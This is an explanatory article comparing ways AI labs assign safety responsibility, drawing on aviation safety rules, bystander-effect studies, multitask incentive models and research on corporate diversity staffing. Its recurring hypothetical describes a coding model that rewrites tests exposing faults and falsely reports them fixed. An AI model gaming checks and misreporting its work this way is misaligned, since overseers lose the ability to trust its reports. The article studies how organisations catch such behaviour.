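# Dedicated safety focal points or a general staff duty: how AI labs assign responsibility for safety

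## What is a safety focal point, and what is the alternative?

A safety focal point is a named person assigned to promote safety among colleagues, either full time or alongside another job. The alternative is a general duty, under which all staff are responsible for safety as part of their ordinary jobs and nobody is specially assigned to it. United Nations officials, among others, call this mainstreaming. Organisations face the same choice with other cross-cutting concerns, such as security, data protection and gender equality, which affect every team's work but aren't any team's main product. Airlines and UN agencies have been trying different approaches for decades, while AI companies came to the problem later.

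Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, take each model through roughly the same stages of training, evaluation and release. In training, engineers run a very large computation, often for weeks or months, that adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs are close to what they want. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so staff have to test the model to find out what it does. This testing, called evaluation, measures how useful the model is and checks for dangerous abilities or unintended conduct. The lab then releases the model to customers. Most of the large labs also publish a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards, and on who decides.

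### One odd result, five arrangements

Suppose an engineer at such a lab is checking a new coding model on a Thursday, with the launch set for the following Wednesday. She gives it a few hundred broken programs to repair. In nine of the runs, the model leaves the fault alone, rewrites the test that would have exposed it, and reports the fault as repaired. The cause may be minor, such as a badly worded instruction or a quirk in the testing software. But training may also have rewarded the model for appearing to succeed, in which case it will behave the same way for customers, in places where nobody is checking. Finding out would take someone about three days, and the engineer's time is already filled with launch tasks.

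If the lab relies on a general duty alone, she is responsible for the problem. She knows the model, the test and the people who built both, so she is well placed to look into it, but she lacks the time. Her manager sets her tasks, writes her performance review and has promised the launch date to his own manager. Everyone in her reporting line, the chain of people who set her tasks, pay and promotion, wants the model out on Wednesday. A good manager will listen to her anyway, but under a bad one she has to choose between dropping the matter and going over his head, which can put her job at risk. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by an engineer who alleges that he lost his job after repeated complaints to his supervisors.

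If her team has a part-time focal point, she can consult him. He is another engineer with the same reporting line as hers. He spends part of his week on safety and the rest on the same launch as everyone else, so he already knows the model. How useful he is depends on whether he has protected time, meaning working hours reserved for safety that a manager may not reassign. For gender focal points in the UN system, UN Women (2024) puts the minimum at 20 per cent of working time. At that rate he has about one day before Wednesday for an inquiry that needs three, and work on the launch may already have used up that day.

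A full-time specialist who sits in the team could start that afternoon. She goes to the team's meetings, reads its code, and works only on safety. Sitting with the team does not determine who her boss is, however. If the launch manager writes her performance review, she is under much the same pressure as the engineer. If a head of safety elsewhere in the company writes it, she can raise objections with less risk to herself.

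The lab might instead have a central safety team of full-time specialists who work on safety for the whole organisation. The engineer sends them her nine runs. They may have seen the same pattern in a different model last spring, which her own colleagues are unlikely to have known about. They also report to a different manager, who has not promised a launch on Wednesday. But they have other models in the queue, and they need a day or so to learn how this one works before they can say whether nine runs in a few hundred are worrying.

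An independent function that reports to the board of directors is the furthest removed from the engineer's work. Its staff answer to people outside the management chain, so no executive with a stake in the launch can cut their pay or move them to other work. But they are likely to be the last to hear of the nine runs, perhaps in a written summary, and they depend on others for the technical account.

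None of these people can delay the launch just because of their position in the company. They need the power to stop, which is the formal right to block or delay a project, training run or release. A company can give that right to a central team, a committee, a single executive, or any employee who sees a danger. It can also build a large, well-funded safety team without giving it that right. The entries on stopping work in the table below therefore describe companies that have made no special rule about it. "Line staff" are the people who build and ship the product, and their managers.

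| Arrangement | Who has time for safety | Who can stop the work | Who knows the work best |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty only | Nobody in particular; each person has to find it among other tasks | The managers who also own the deadline | Line staff, who are also the only people looking after safety |
| Part-time focal points inside teams | The focal point, for a share of the week, if managers respect it | The same managers; the focal point can advise and complain | Line staff, the focal point among them |
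| Full-time specialists inside teams | The specialist, all week | The same managers, unless the specialist holds a written veto | Line staff, with the specialist close behind on this team's work |
| Central safety team | The whole unit, spread over many projects | Senior executives, on the unit's advice | Line staff; the unit knows the hazards better and sees across projects |
| Independent function reporting to the board | Its own staff, mainly for review and not for daily work | The board, on the function's advice | Line staff; the function relies on what they disclose |

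Safety staff who work further from the product team tend to have more time and more freedom from its deadlines, but less knowledge of its work. There are exceptions. A specialist who built models for five years before joining the central team still knows how to read a training log, and a part-time focal point whose manager firmly supports them may have more freedom than a reviewer whose reports the board never reads.

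### Combining them

An organisation can have several of these arrangements at once, and the bodies with the longest experience mostly recommend this. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 2021) recalled in a resolution that mainstreaming does not "substitute for gender units or focal points". An earlier UN study of gender focal points recommended that the focal point act as a facilitator, catalyst and adviser, while senior managers remain accountable for results.

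Civil aviation has put the same division into its rules, in more detail. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global standards for air transport, expects states to make airlines and other aviation businesses run a safety management system, a set of structures, duties and procedures for finding hazards and dealing with them. The latest version of the standard, in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), becomes applicable on 26 November 2026. A short appendix requires each company to identify an accountable executive, who answers for the system whatever other functions he or she has and cannot pass that responsibility on. The company must also appoint a safety manager as the focal point, to implement and maintain the system, and make safety a general duty by spelling out the safety responsibilities of every manager and of employees.

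The accountable executive and the safety manager differ most in what they may decide. According to ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), the accountable executive has final authority over all safety issues and over operations, including the authority to stop them. The executive cannot delegate accountability for the safety management system, or certain tasks such as providing money and staff and setting the limits of acceptable risk. The safety manager advises the executive and the line managers, helps identify hazards, follows up corrective actions, reports on safety performance and organises training. The manual's list of the safety manager's functions does not include a right to halt operations, and even on the company's highest safety committee the safety manager is only an adviser. The focal point in aviation therefore does not normally hold a veto, but has direct access to the executive,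 who does.

Access of that kind is of little use if the person reached cannot act, so American regulators specified who may fill the senior role. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), the accountable executive must have final authority over the company's certified operations and control the money and staff needed for them. A vice-president for safety with no budget would not qualify. The executive must then designate "sufficient management personnel" to coordinate the system, monitor whether safeguards work and report back regularly. The company's safety policy must also define the accountability of other managers, within their own areas, and of employees. A business whose single pilot does everything is exempt from the duty to designate managers.

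The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) uses the term "focal point" in its material on pilot training organisations. *Regulation (EU) 2020/2193* (2020) says that the safety manager of a complex organisation "should act as the focal point" for the safety management system. The same material asks for a policy that enforces safety as "one primary responsibility of all managers", so EASA evidently saw no conflict between the two. British guidance for larger air operators, in UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system*, repeats the focal-point wording.

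How much time a safety manager should spend on the role depends on the size of the company. EASA lets the head of a simple organisation, or someone with an operational job there, also serve as its safety manager. For anything larger, a working paper hosted by the UK Flight Safety Committee (UKFSC) treats the range of functions as normally a full-time role. ICAO allows either arrangement, provided the other duties create no conflict of interest. Its examples of conflicts include a finance manager who, as safety manager, would compete with himself for funds, and a person who runs an operation and also judges how safe it is. ICAO prefers someone who takes no direct part in delivering the service but has a working knowledge of it. This is an attempt to keep the distance of a central team while avoiding its ignorance of detail.

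In aviation, a company following ICAO's manual also decides in advance which managers may accept which level of risk, in proportion to their general authority over decisions and resources. Any risk above a manager's level goes to somebody more senior. At the lab, the launch manager could then approve a cosmetic fault himself, while a model that rewrites its own tests would go to an executive who can move the launch date, together with a specialist's opinion. The scheme works only if people agree beforehand whether nine odd runs are more like the first case or the second. Airlines can draw on a long record of accidents and near misses when they set these levels, but AI developers have a much shorter record.

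These aviation rules and advisory documents show what regulators decided, but they don't measure whether companies with a well-placed safety manager have fewer accidents than companies without one. They also don't settle the argument over AI, because people who agree that a lab needs both a general duty and some specialists can still disagree about which matters more.

Supporters of a general duty argue that the staff nearest the model catch problems first, and that a separate department lets everyone else stop thinking about safety. Elon Musk put this bluntly when he told critics of his company xAI that "everyone's job is safety" and that separate departments are often "fake", as CryptoRank reported. Supporters of specialists reply that a duty with no set hours, named person or authority is the first thing staff drop in the week before a launch. Both arguments apply to the engineer who found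 the nine runs. She found them because she was close to the work, but that work may also leave her no time to pursue them.

It can be hard to tell which arrangement a lab has. In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was merging safety and research under one vice-president. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relayed a report that the company had broken up its central team for catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. In both accounts, the company still has people working on these dangers. The accounts differ on whether those people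 form a unit and who their boss is, and job titles alone would not settle either point.

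## Why might a duty that everyone shares be neglected?

The nine odd runs can go unexamined even if nobody at the lab is careless. Suppose the engineer posts them in a channel that forty colleagues read, and all forty sincerely agree that safety is part of their job. It may still be that nobody has examined the runs by launch day. Psychologists have studied what people do when somebody else could act in their place. Economists have modelled what workers do when they must divide their hours between two tasks, and when an employer asks one person to look for evidence on both sides of a question.

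### Waiting for somebody else

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) proposed diffusion of responsibility to explain why witnesses to an emergency sometimes do nothing. They had in mind the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours had reportedly watched without calling the police. Someone who is the only person to hear a cry for help bears all the pressure to act. If five people hear it, they share that pressure and any blame for doing nothing. If they can't see one another, each may also assume that somebody else is already helping.

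To test the idea, the experimenters put psychology students alone in small rooms, each with headphones and a microphone, to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not confer. Every other voice a student heard was a recording. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went quiet. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure, and ended the trial after six minutes if the student had not done so. They mainly varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

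| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported by the end of the seizure | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed that four others could hear it. No student who had waited three minutes without reporting it did so later.

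The students who stayed in their rooms seemed worried. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Students in the larger groups also said that the other listeners hadn't affected what they did, although the response times suggest otherwise. A company that asks its staff whether they feel responsible for safety could likewise get a reassuring but misleading answer.

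Although each person in a larger group was less likely to help, the victim's overall chance of getting help by the end of the seizure was about the same, because more people could act. If each of n bystanders has a probability P of acting, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Applying this formula, which Darley and Latané also used, to the percentages in the table gives the victim an 85 per cent chance of help by the end of the seizure with one bystander, 86 per cent with two and 84 per cent with five. But help came later with the larger group. Forty-five seconds into the seizure, the victim had about a 50 per cent chance of having been helped if there was one bystander, and no chance if there were five. Such a delay matters a great deal when a lab is about to release a model.

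These were small groups of students, but many researchers have repeated the exercise since. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 results covering more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others had a modest effect, reducing helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous and when the bystanders knew one another. Fischer and colleagues think danger weakens it because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly. The Psychologist described an earlier experiment by Fischer in which a man became violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50 per cent of participants went to help if they were alone and 6 per cent if they had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

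These findings point in both directions for a lab. Colleagues know each other, which should help. But an odd test result is a much less obvious sign of danger than a large violent man, since it draws little attention and may mean nothing.

People in real emergencies have also received help more often than laboratory studies suggested. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the recordings, although on average fewer than four of the roughly 16 bystanders did so. The odds of help were 10 per cent higher with each additional bystander. The researchers also note that later work has questioned the Genovese story.

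That is good evidence that having many responsible people is itself a protection. It applies only partly to a lab, however, because anyone can recognise a fight, and Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming gesture as an intervention. Forty readers make it more likely that somebody will answer the engineer's message, but answering takes much less work than a three-day investigation.

*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) examined whether employees tell managers about problems, a situation closer to that of a lab. The researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults, according to the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2019). In all three studies, people were less willing to raise a problem if they thought others knew about it too. This held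 even after accounting for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they expected it to do any good. The survey alone could not show what caused the silence, but the experiments make this explanation more credible.

Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest where an employee's peers get on well with their managers, since any of those peers could easily pass the news upwards. A friendly team with approachable bosses may therefore be more exposed to this failure than a tense one. Appointing a focal point helps because everybody then knows who is supposed to reply, but it doesn't give that person time to look into the runs.

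### One worker, two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how workers divide their time among tasks, and begins with a dispute about teachers' pay. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, the teachers will probably work harder at whatever the tests cover. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would then put less effort into encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

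The model describes an employer who wants two things from the same worker. At the lab, these are shipping the product and keeping it safe. Let t₁ be the effort that an engineer gives to shipping and t₂ the effort she gives to safety, both in hours. An hour on shipping earns her b₁, and an hour on safety earns her b₂. Working also costs her something in tiredness and lost leisure. This cost, written C, depends only on her total hours, because an hour of one task tires her as much as an hour of the other. She divides her time so as to make this sum as large as possible:

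b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Suppose that an hour of shipping earns her b₁ = 10 and an hour of safety work earns her b₂ = 6. Each hour she moves from safety to shipping gains her 4, and C stays the same because her total hours don't change. She therefore moves all her safety hours to shipping. In general, she adds hours to a task until its hourly reward equals the cost of one more hour of work, C′(t₁ + t₂). That cost is the same for both tasks, so she can be willing to work on both only if b₁ = b₂. Under these assumptions, a small difference in rewards is enough to make her drop safety altogether.

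Many real engineers would do some safety work without being rewarded for it. But the argument also applies to rewards other than cash. A lab that pays everyone a flat salary and promotes the people who ship has set a high b₁, because promotion is a reward for shipping.

An employer can reward only what it can observe, which makes it hard to fix the problem by raising b₂ to match b₁. A launch has a date and a customer count, but a good week of safety work may leave nothing to observe. A week with no findings can mean that staff thoroughly searched a sound model or that they didn't search at all. Any measure of such work will be noisy, so pay based on it will vary with luck. Most people dislike that, so the employer has to compensate them for the risk.

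Holmstrom and Milgrom put the cost of this risk at ½rb²σ² for each task, where r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk, b is the reward for the task, and σ² is the variance of the errors in measuring it. If the employer sets the same reward for shipping and safety, and the errors are independent, the total is ½rb²(σ₁² + σ₂²). A very noisy safety measure makes that total large, however precisely the employer can measure shipping. The employer can reduce it only by lowering b, which also weakens the incentive to ship because the two rewards have to stay equal.

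If the employer cannot measure safety at all, b₂ is zero, so b₁ has to be zero too, and the best contract is a fixed wage. The worker still puts in some effort, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are content to work up to a certain limit without extra reward. Below that limit they don't mind how they split their time, and will split it as the employer asks. In one of the paper's examples, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes remodelling on time, but not how much care he takes. If care is essential, the owner does better with a fixed fee than with a bonus for finishing early, even though the delay is a nuisance.

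A frontier lab would find it hard to stop rewarding people for shipping, but it could restrict how they use their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat rules about what staff may do during working hours as a substitute for rewards, most useful where performance is hard to measure. Protected time for safety work can work the same way. If a manager really can't fill Friday with launch tasks, the higher reward for launch work won't draw staff away from safety work that day.

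The other solution is to divide the jobs. In the two-worker version of their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should never make both workers responsible for the same task. A worker whose pay depends on a task bears some of the risk that it will be measured inaccurately, so sharing the task exposes two people to that risk for the same amount of work. The employer should also give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. It can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from other tasks, while the second gets weaker incentives and a somewhat lighter load. At a lab, this would mean having safety specialists whose pay and promotion don't rise with launches.

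The model has some support from outside the laboratory and the classroom. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on companies that sold electronic components, some through their own salespeople and some through independent agents on commission. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was the difficulty of measuring what each salesperson had sold. This fits the idea that employers weaken incentives when measurement is poor, but it is not direct evidence about whether workers neglect a duty like safety.

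Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that an employer cannot always separate quality from output. A lab can hand the investigation of nine odd runs to a specialist, but not the care with which an engineer words an instruction or reads a training log, because that care is part of building the model. They also note that some tasks support each other. If fixing an unreliable test helps an engineer both ship and find faults, a reward for shipping may increase safety work too. The case for splitting the jobs is therefore strongest when the safety work takes separate time and doesn't bring the launch closer.

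### Asking one person to argue both sides

Even an engineer with plenty of time may have an awkward task if her manager asks her to set out the reasons both for launching on Wednesday and for waiting. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that two people assigned opposite sides will often gather more evidence than one person assigned both. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out the argument compactly.

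A decision maker can keep to an existing plan or change it in one of two directions. If a lab plans a release to a few customers, for example, she could choose a full launch or a postponement instead. Evidence for either change may or may not exist. She can't check how hard her staff have searched for it, and she can't write a contract that depends on the strength of what they find. She can only tie their rewards to her final decision.

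Now suppose that she gives both searches to one investigator. If he finds a good reason to launch fully and a good reason to postpone, they cancel out and the plan stays the same. It also stays the same if he finds nothing or never looks. If she rewarded him for an unchanged plan, he could earn the reward without doing any work. She therefore has to reward him for a change of plan, but then, once he has found a reason for one change, finding a reason for the opposite change can lose him the reward.

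Suppose, for example, that each search has a 30 per cent chance of producing evidence. With one search, the investigator has a 30 per cent chance of his reward. With two, he has a 42 per cent chance, because he is rewarded only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search takes as much effort as the first but adds only 12 percentage points.

Two advocates will make the same two searches for less money. Each gets a reward only if the decision goes their way, and searching raises the chance of that from zero to 21 per cent (0.3 × 0.7, since the opponent must find nothing). If a search takes effort worth K, each advocate needs a reward of K/0.21 and collects it 21 per cent of the time, so the pair cost 2K on average, which just covers their effort. The single investigator needs a reward of K/0.12 before he will make both searches, and he collects it 42 per cent of the time, at an average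 cost of 3.5K. If each search had a 50 per cent chance of success, the second would not raise his chance of a reward at all, so no reward of this kind could persuade him to make it.

The result depends on people working for the reward. An engineer who badly wants to know whether her model is safe may look for evidence on both sides anyway. The result may depend less than it seems on tying rewards to decisions. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the analysis to contracts that depend on the information supplied and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

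At most labs, the product team and its managers already argue for the launch because they have committed to a date. A specialist assigned to look for reasons to wait can argue the other side, though this role doesn't give her the authority to delay the launch. Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can forge or hide evidence, but a real specialist might leave out the tests that went well. Whoever decides will therefore need to hear from people who know the AI model well enough to notice what she left out.

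Beniers and colleagues split the search into two periods and found that an early success by one advocate discourages the other, who can then hope for nothing better than keeping the existing plan. To keep both searching, the employer has to reward that outcome too, which costs more. The employer pays less if the advocates search in turn and the later one's reward depends on what the earlier one found. Government budgets often work like this, with a spending ministry making its case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. However, searching in turn makes the decision slower or the search less complete. If a lab lets the product team go first and keeps the Wednesday date, the safety specialist will run short of time.

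### Counting the hours

Suppose a lab has forty engineers who work 40 hours a week and spend 10 per cent of that time on safety. Together they supply 160 hours a week, as many as four full-time specialists. When a deadline approaches, the engineers keep only a share s of their safety hours. The specialists keep all of theirs, but they know the product less well, so an hour of their work is worth a fraction k of an engineer's hour. The engineers now supply 160s hours and the specialists supply the equivalent of 160k, so the specialists do better only if k exceeds s.

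If the deadline takes half of the engineers' safety time, s is 0.5 and the general duty yields 80 hours. Specialists who are nearly as good as insiders, with k at 0.8, yield 128 hours. But if the specialists need much of the week just to understand the model, k is 0.4 and they yield 64 hours, so the lab would do better to leave the work with its engineers, even under deadline pressure.

In a quiet week s is 1, and specialists supply less than the general duty unless they are at least as productive as insiders. If one week in four is a deadline week, s averages 0.875 over the year. The general duty then supplies an average of 140 hours a week, against 128 from specialists with k at 0.8. A lab could conclude from its annual figures that the shared duty was working well, even though half of the hours were lost just before each model release.

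Both s and k can change. A specialist who sits with the team for six months will raise her k, which may exceed 1 on some problems if she has seen the same fault in three other models. Managers can raise s by protecting the engineers' time, or reduce the specialists' safety hours by borrowing the specialists for launch work.

Total hours also don't show how soon one person could finish a task. The inquiry into the nine runs takes an insider 24 hours, or three working days. An engineer with four safety hours a week would need six weeks to finish it alone, or twelve if the deadline halved those hours. A specialist with k at 0.8 would need 30 hours, just under four working days. Even with k at 0.4, she would finish in seven and a half days, although the weekly totals favour the engineers in that case. Several engineers could pool their hours, but somebody would have to coordinate them, and each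 would have to learn what the others had done.

For noticing problems, however, a general duty has the advantage. If each of the forty engineers has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a given fault in a given week, the formula for bystanders gives an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them will spot it. Four specialists would each need a 40 per cent chance to do as well. This assumes that the engineers notice faults independently and that whoever notices one speaks up. Hussain and colleagues found that people are less likely to speak up when they think others already know. It also assumes that the engineers keep looking, which they might leave to the specialists if the lab has them too.

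Line staff can also act while a fault is still easy to fix. An engineer who sees, before training starts, that the scoring rule would reward a model for rewriting its own tests can correct it that afternoon. If a specialist discovers the same fault a week before release, she may have to ask people who have promised a release date to repeat weeks of training.

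## Do organisations that appoint specialists get better results?

The hours and probabilities in these examples are invented, so they can't show how much specialists achieve in a real organisation, or how much everyone else relaxes once specialists are appointed. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from American companies that were trying to get more women and black people into management. Like safety, diversity is a cross-cutting concern, but it is easier to study because larger private employers must report their staff numbers by race, sex and type of job to the federal government each year.

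### Who was responsible in 708 workplaces

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination at nearly all employers, so American managers already had a general duty not to discriminate. Many companies then added programmes, and Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) compared seven of these programmes in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*. They combined official staff counts with a telephone survey in which personnel managers said which programmes their workplace had used, and when. The sample covered 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years of data per workplace.

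Three of the programmes made somebody responsible for diversity. Some employers appointed full-time diversity staff. Others set up a committee or task force of people from different departments, who kept their usual jobs. The most common choice was an affirmative action plan, in which the employer reviews its workforce every year and sets goals for the fair representation of women and minorities. Under federal rules, government contractors must put a member of staff in charge of the plan, with authority, resources and access to top management. *The Architecture of Inclusion* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2007) points out that this person may have other duties. A company with a plan could therefore have something like a part-time focal point rather than a full-time specialist.

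Two other programmes were meant to strengthen the general duty. Diversity training taught managers about the law and bias, and diversity evaluations rated them on their own record. The last two, networking and mentoring, were intended to give women and minorities useful contacts and advice.

Kalev and colleagues expected assigned responsibility to matter most. They argued that managers with production quotas and financial targets to meet tend to neglect a goal that is "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility". To test this, they compared each workplace before and after it adopted a programme, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as its industry or a long-standing culture. They also adjusted for national trends and for changes in the workplace's size, its legal troubles and the supply of workers.

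The table gives the average percentage of managers from each group just before employers adopted a programme, followed by the estimated percentage with the programme in place. "No clear change" means the estimated effect was small enough to be due to chance.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | 13.2 → 14.2 | No clear change | 2.4 → 2.5 |
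| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7 → 17.1 | 1.4 → 1.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 |
| Diversity committee | 23.0 → 26.2 | 1.4 → 1.8 | 2.0 → 2.2 |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | 1.7 → 1.6 | No clear change |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | 16.0 → 16.8 | No clear change | 2.4 → 2.2 |
| Networking | 19.3 → 20.6 | No clear change | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Mentoring | No clear change | 1.7 → 2.1 | No clear change |

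The researchers measured the effect in odds, meaning the share of managers who belong to a group divided by the share who don't. White women held 23 per cent of management jobs at employers that were about to set up a committee, so their odds were 0.23 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.30. A committee raised those odds by 19 per cent, to about 0.36, which corresponds to the 26.2 per cent share in the table.

Diversity staff and committees were the only programmes followed by gains for all three groups, but the gains were small in absolute terms. Committees increased black women's share of management by almost 30 per cent, which amounts to four more black women in every thousand managers.

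Training and evaluations did much worse, even though both were aimed at the managers who made the decisions. Evaluations are an attempt to reward the neglected task as well as the main one, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model recommends. They were followed by a modest gain for white women and a loss for black men. A lab that adds a line about safety to every engineer's performance review shouldn't assume this will be enough.

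### Making the other programmes work

Appointing someone may also affect how well other programmes work. Kalev and colleagues compared the effects of training, evaluations, networking and mentoring in workplaces with and without a plan, a committee or diversity staff. Where somebody was responsible, each of the four programmes worked better for one group.

Mentoring made the largest difference. Adding up the study's coefficients gives a rise of about 35 per cent in black women's odds of being in management after workplaces with assigned responsibility introduced mentoring. Workplaces without assigned responsibility showed no clear change. Training and evaluations also had better results for white women where responsibility was assigned, with their odds rising by roughly 7 per cent after training and 10 per cent after evaluations. Networking still went with a fall in black men's odds, but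 the fall was about 5 per cent in workplaces with assigned responsibility, compared with 16 per cent in those without.

At employers where nobody was responsible for diversity, white men's odds of being in management rose by about a third after managers began to be rated on their diversity record. There was no such rise where somebody was responsible. The study doesn't establish why, but a manager can easily satisfy a rating on paper if nobody follows it up.

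Most of the workplaces that assigned responsibility had only an affirmative action plan, the cheapest way of doing so. By 2002, 63 per cent of all the workplaces had a plan, 19 per cent had a committee and 11 per cent had full-time staff. The improvement in the other programmes is therefore partly evidence that it helps to give somebody the responsibility alongside another job.

The main weakness of the study is that employers chose whether to adopt a programme. A new chief executive might appoint a diversity manager and also begin promoting more women herself, in which case the effect of her decisions would be wrongly attributed to the appointment. Kalev and colleagues checked for events in the two or three years before adoption that might have caused both changes. They also repeated the analysis using only employers that adopted a given programme at some point. The results held up in both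 checks, which makes this kind of explanation less likely, but the checks can't rule out the effect of a change of leadership in the same year as adoption.

The survey also recorded only whether a programme existed, not how many hours the responsible person had, how senior they were or what they could decide. The official counts put all managers above first-line supervisor into a single category, so they did not distinguish promotions to the lowest of these levels from promotions to the highest.

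### Managers on a committee, or an expert in an office?

A specialist can know a lot about a concern and still be absent when colleagues make the decisions that affect it. The legal scholar Susan Sturm saw this happen to university diversity officers, who rarely deal with the professors who decide whom to hire. She found that at the University of Michigan, senior administrators and regular faculty had taken on the work themselves, with good results for women in science and engineering.

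Dobbin and Kalev used the company data to test her idea. A task force usually brings together heads of departments, who look for solutions and then introduce them in their own units. It costs little and may meet irregularly. Yet task forces raised the odds more than full-time staff did for white women (19 per cent against 11) and black women (27 per cent against 13). For black men, full-time staff did slightly better (14 per cent against 12).

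Dobbin and Kalev conclude that task forces are more effective, but the evidence is a little weaker than that suggests. A rough calculation from the margins of error, treating the estimates as independent, shows that only the gap for black women is clearly larger than chance would produce. Before the changes, white women also held 23 per cent of management jobs at employers that set up task forces, compared with about 16 per cent at employers that appointed staff, so the two groups may have been different kinds of company.

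Even so, a committee of busy managers could match a full-time expert, which supports the view that people close to the work are best placed to change it. This doesn't show that a general duty works, because the task force members had a specific assignment, monitored progress and had colleagues who expected to hear about it. They were closer to part-time focal points with enough rank to change how their own departments worked.

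The same group later studied how full-time specialists affect a company's ordinary procedures. In *Rage against the Iron Cage*, Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015) followed 816 workplaces over the same years and examined five procedures that companies had introduced partly to make hiring and promotion fairer: tests for management jobs, performance ratings, grievance procedures, notices that told existing staff about vacancies, and written rules on which jobs lead to which.

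Some of these procedures backfired without oversight. After job tests were introduced at companies with no diversity manager and no federal contract that exposed them to inspection, the shares of management jobs held by white women and by black, Hispanic and Asian men and women each fell by between 10 and 17 per cent. Hiring managers can test only some candidates, or ignore the scores. Where the company had a diversity manager, the losses disappeared for every group except black men and black women.

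Dobbin and colleagues estimated how a diversity manager changed the effect of five procedures on eight groups, giving 40 estimates. Fourteen shifted clearly towards greater diversity and one shifted away from it. Chance alone would produce about two clear shifts in either direction. It made no difference whether the manager was there when the procedure began or arrived later, so a company can still benefit from appointing somebody to look after existing rules.

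The article says that, on average, diversity managers increased the share of all seven under-represented groups, but its own table shows a statistically clear gain for only five. When the analysis separates out the procedures that a diversity manager can oversee, the effect of the appointment alone is negative for black and Hispanic men and women and for Asian men. For black women, the coefficients imply that the odds fell by about 15 per cent after a company with none of the five procedures appointed a diversity manager, but rose by more than 20 per cent if the company had performance ratings, vacancy notices and a grievance procedure.

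The negative figure is uncertain, since more than nine-tenths of companies had performance ratings by 2002 and very few can have had no procedures at all. But it fits the rest of the evidence, which suggests that these specialists did most of their good by improving processes that other people carried out. Kalev and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lauren Edelman and Stephen Petterson, which similarly found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own but did expand recruitment programmes that increased it.

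Line managers also did some things well without a specialist. When companies ran special programmes to recruit women, white women's share of management jobs rose from 22.0 to 24.3 per cent in the average workplace, and having a diversity manager made no clear difference. Dobbin and colleagues think such programmes work because managers who go out looking for candidates come to believe in the effort, though the researchers could not observe this directly. Recruitment gives managers a definite task, such as visiting a college to find applicants, whereas a manager who receives a job test score is being told to distrust his own judgement and may find a way round the test.

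### Having to explain yourself

If diversity managers rarely make hiring decisions, they must influence the people who do. Dobbin and Kalev, in *Why Firms Need Diversity Managers and Task Forces*, combined the survey results with interviews at 89 firms in and around Atlanta, Boston, Chicago and San Francisco. Diversity managers said their main job was to keep asking line managers about their choices. One, at an electronics firm near Boston, described going back to a manager who had filled a vacancy and asking "why this person, why not that person?"

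Psychologists call the effect of such questions evaluation apprehension. People who expect to explain a decision tend to take more care over it, even if nobody ends up asking. A line manager at a food company, who would have to answer such questions, said much the same. He said that if he had the chance to hire six women as delivery drivers and chose none of them, he might have good reasons, but he would have to give them, and that "keeps you honest". His account is better evidence than those of the diversity managers, who had an obvious interest in describing their own work as useful.

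A single specialist can ask about far more decisions than she could investigate herself. At a lab, she might ask every team each week which odd results it had closed and why. The engineer with nine suspicious runs would then have to explain why she left them alone, and her manager would have to explain not giving her the three days to investigate them. The specialist would have to know enough to recognise a poor answer.

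The effects took years to build up. In this chapter, Dobbin and Kalev estimate them at about seven years after an appointment. By then, a task force had raised white women's share of management from about 20 to 23 per cent. A lab that releases several models a year would want to know sooner whether a new arrangement was working.

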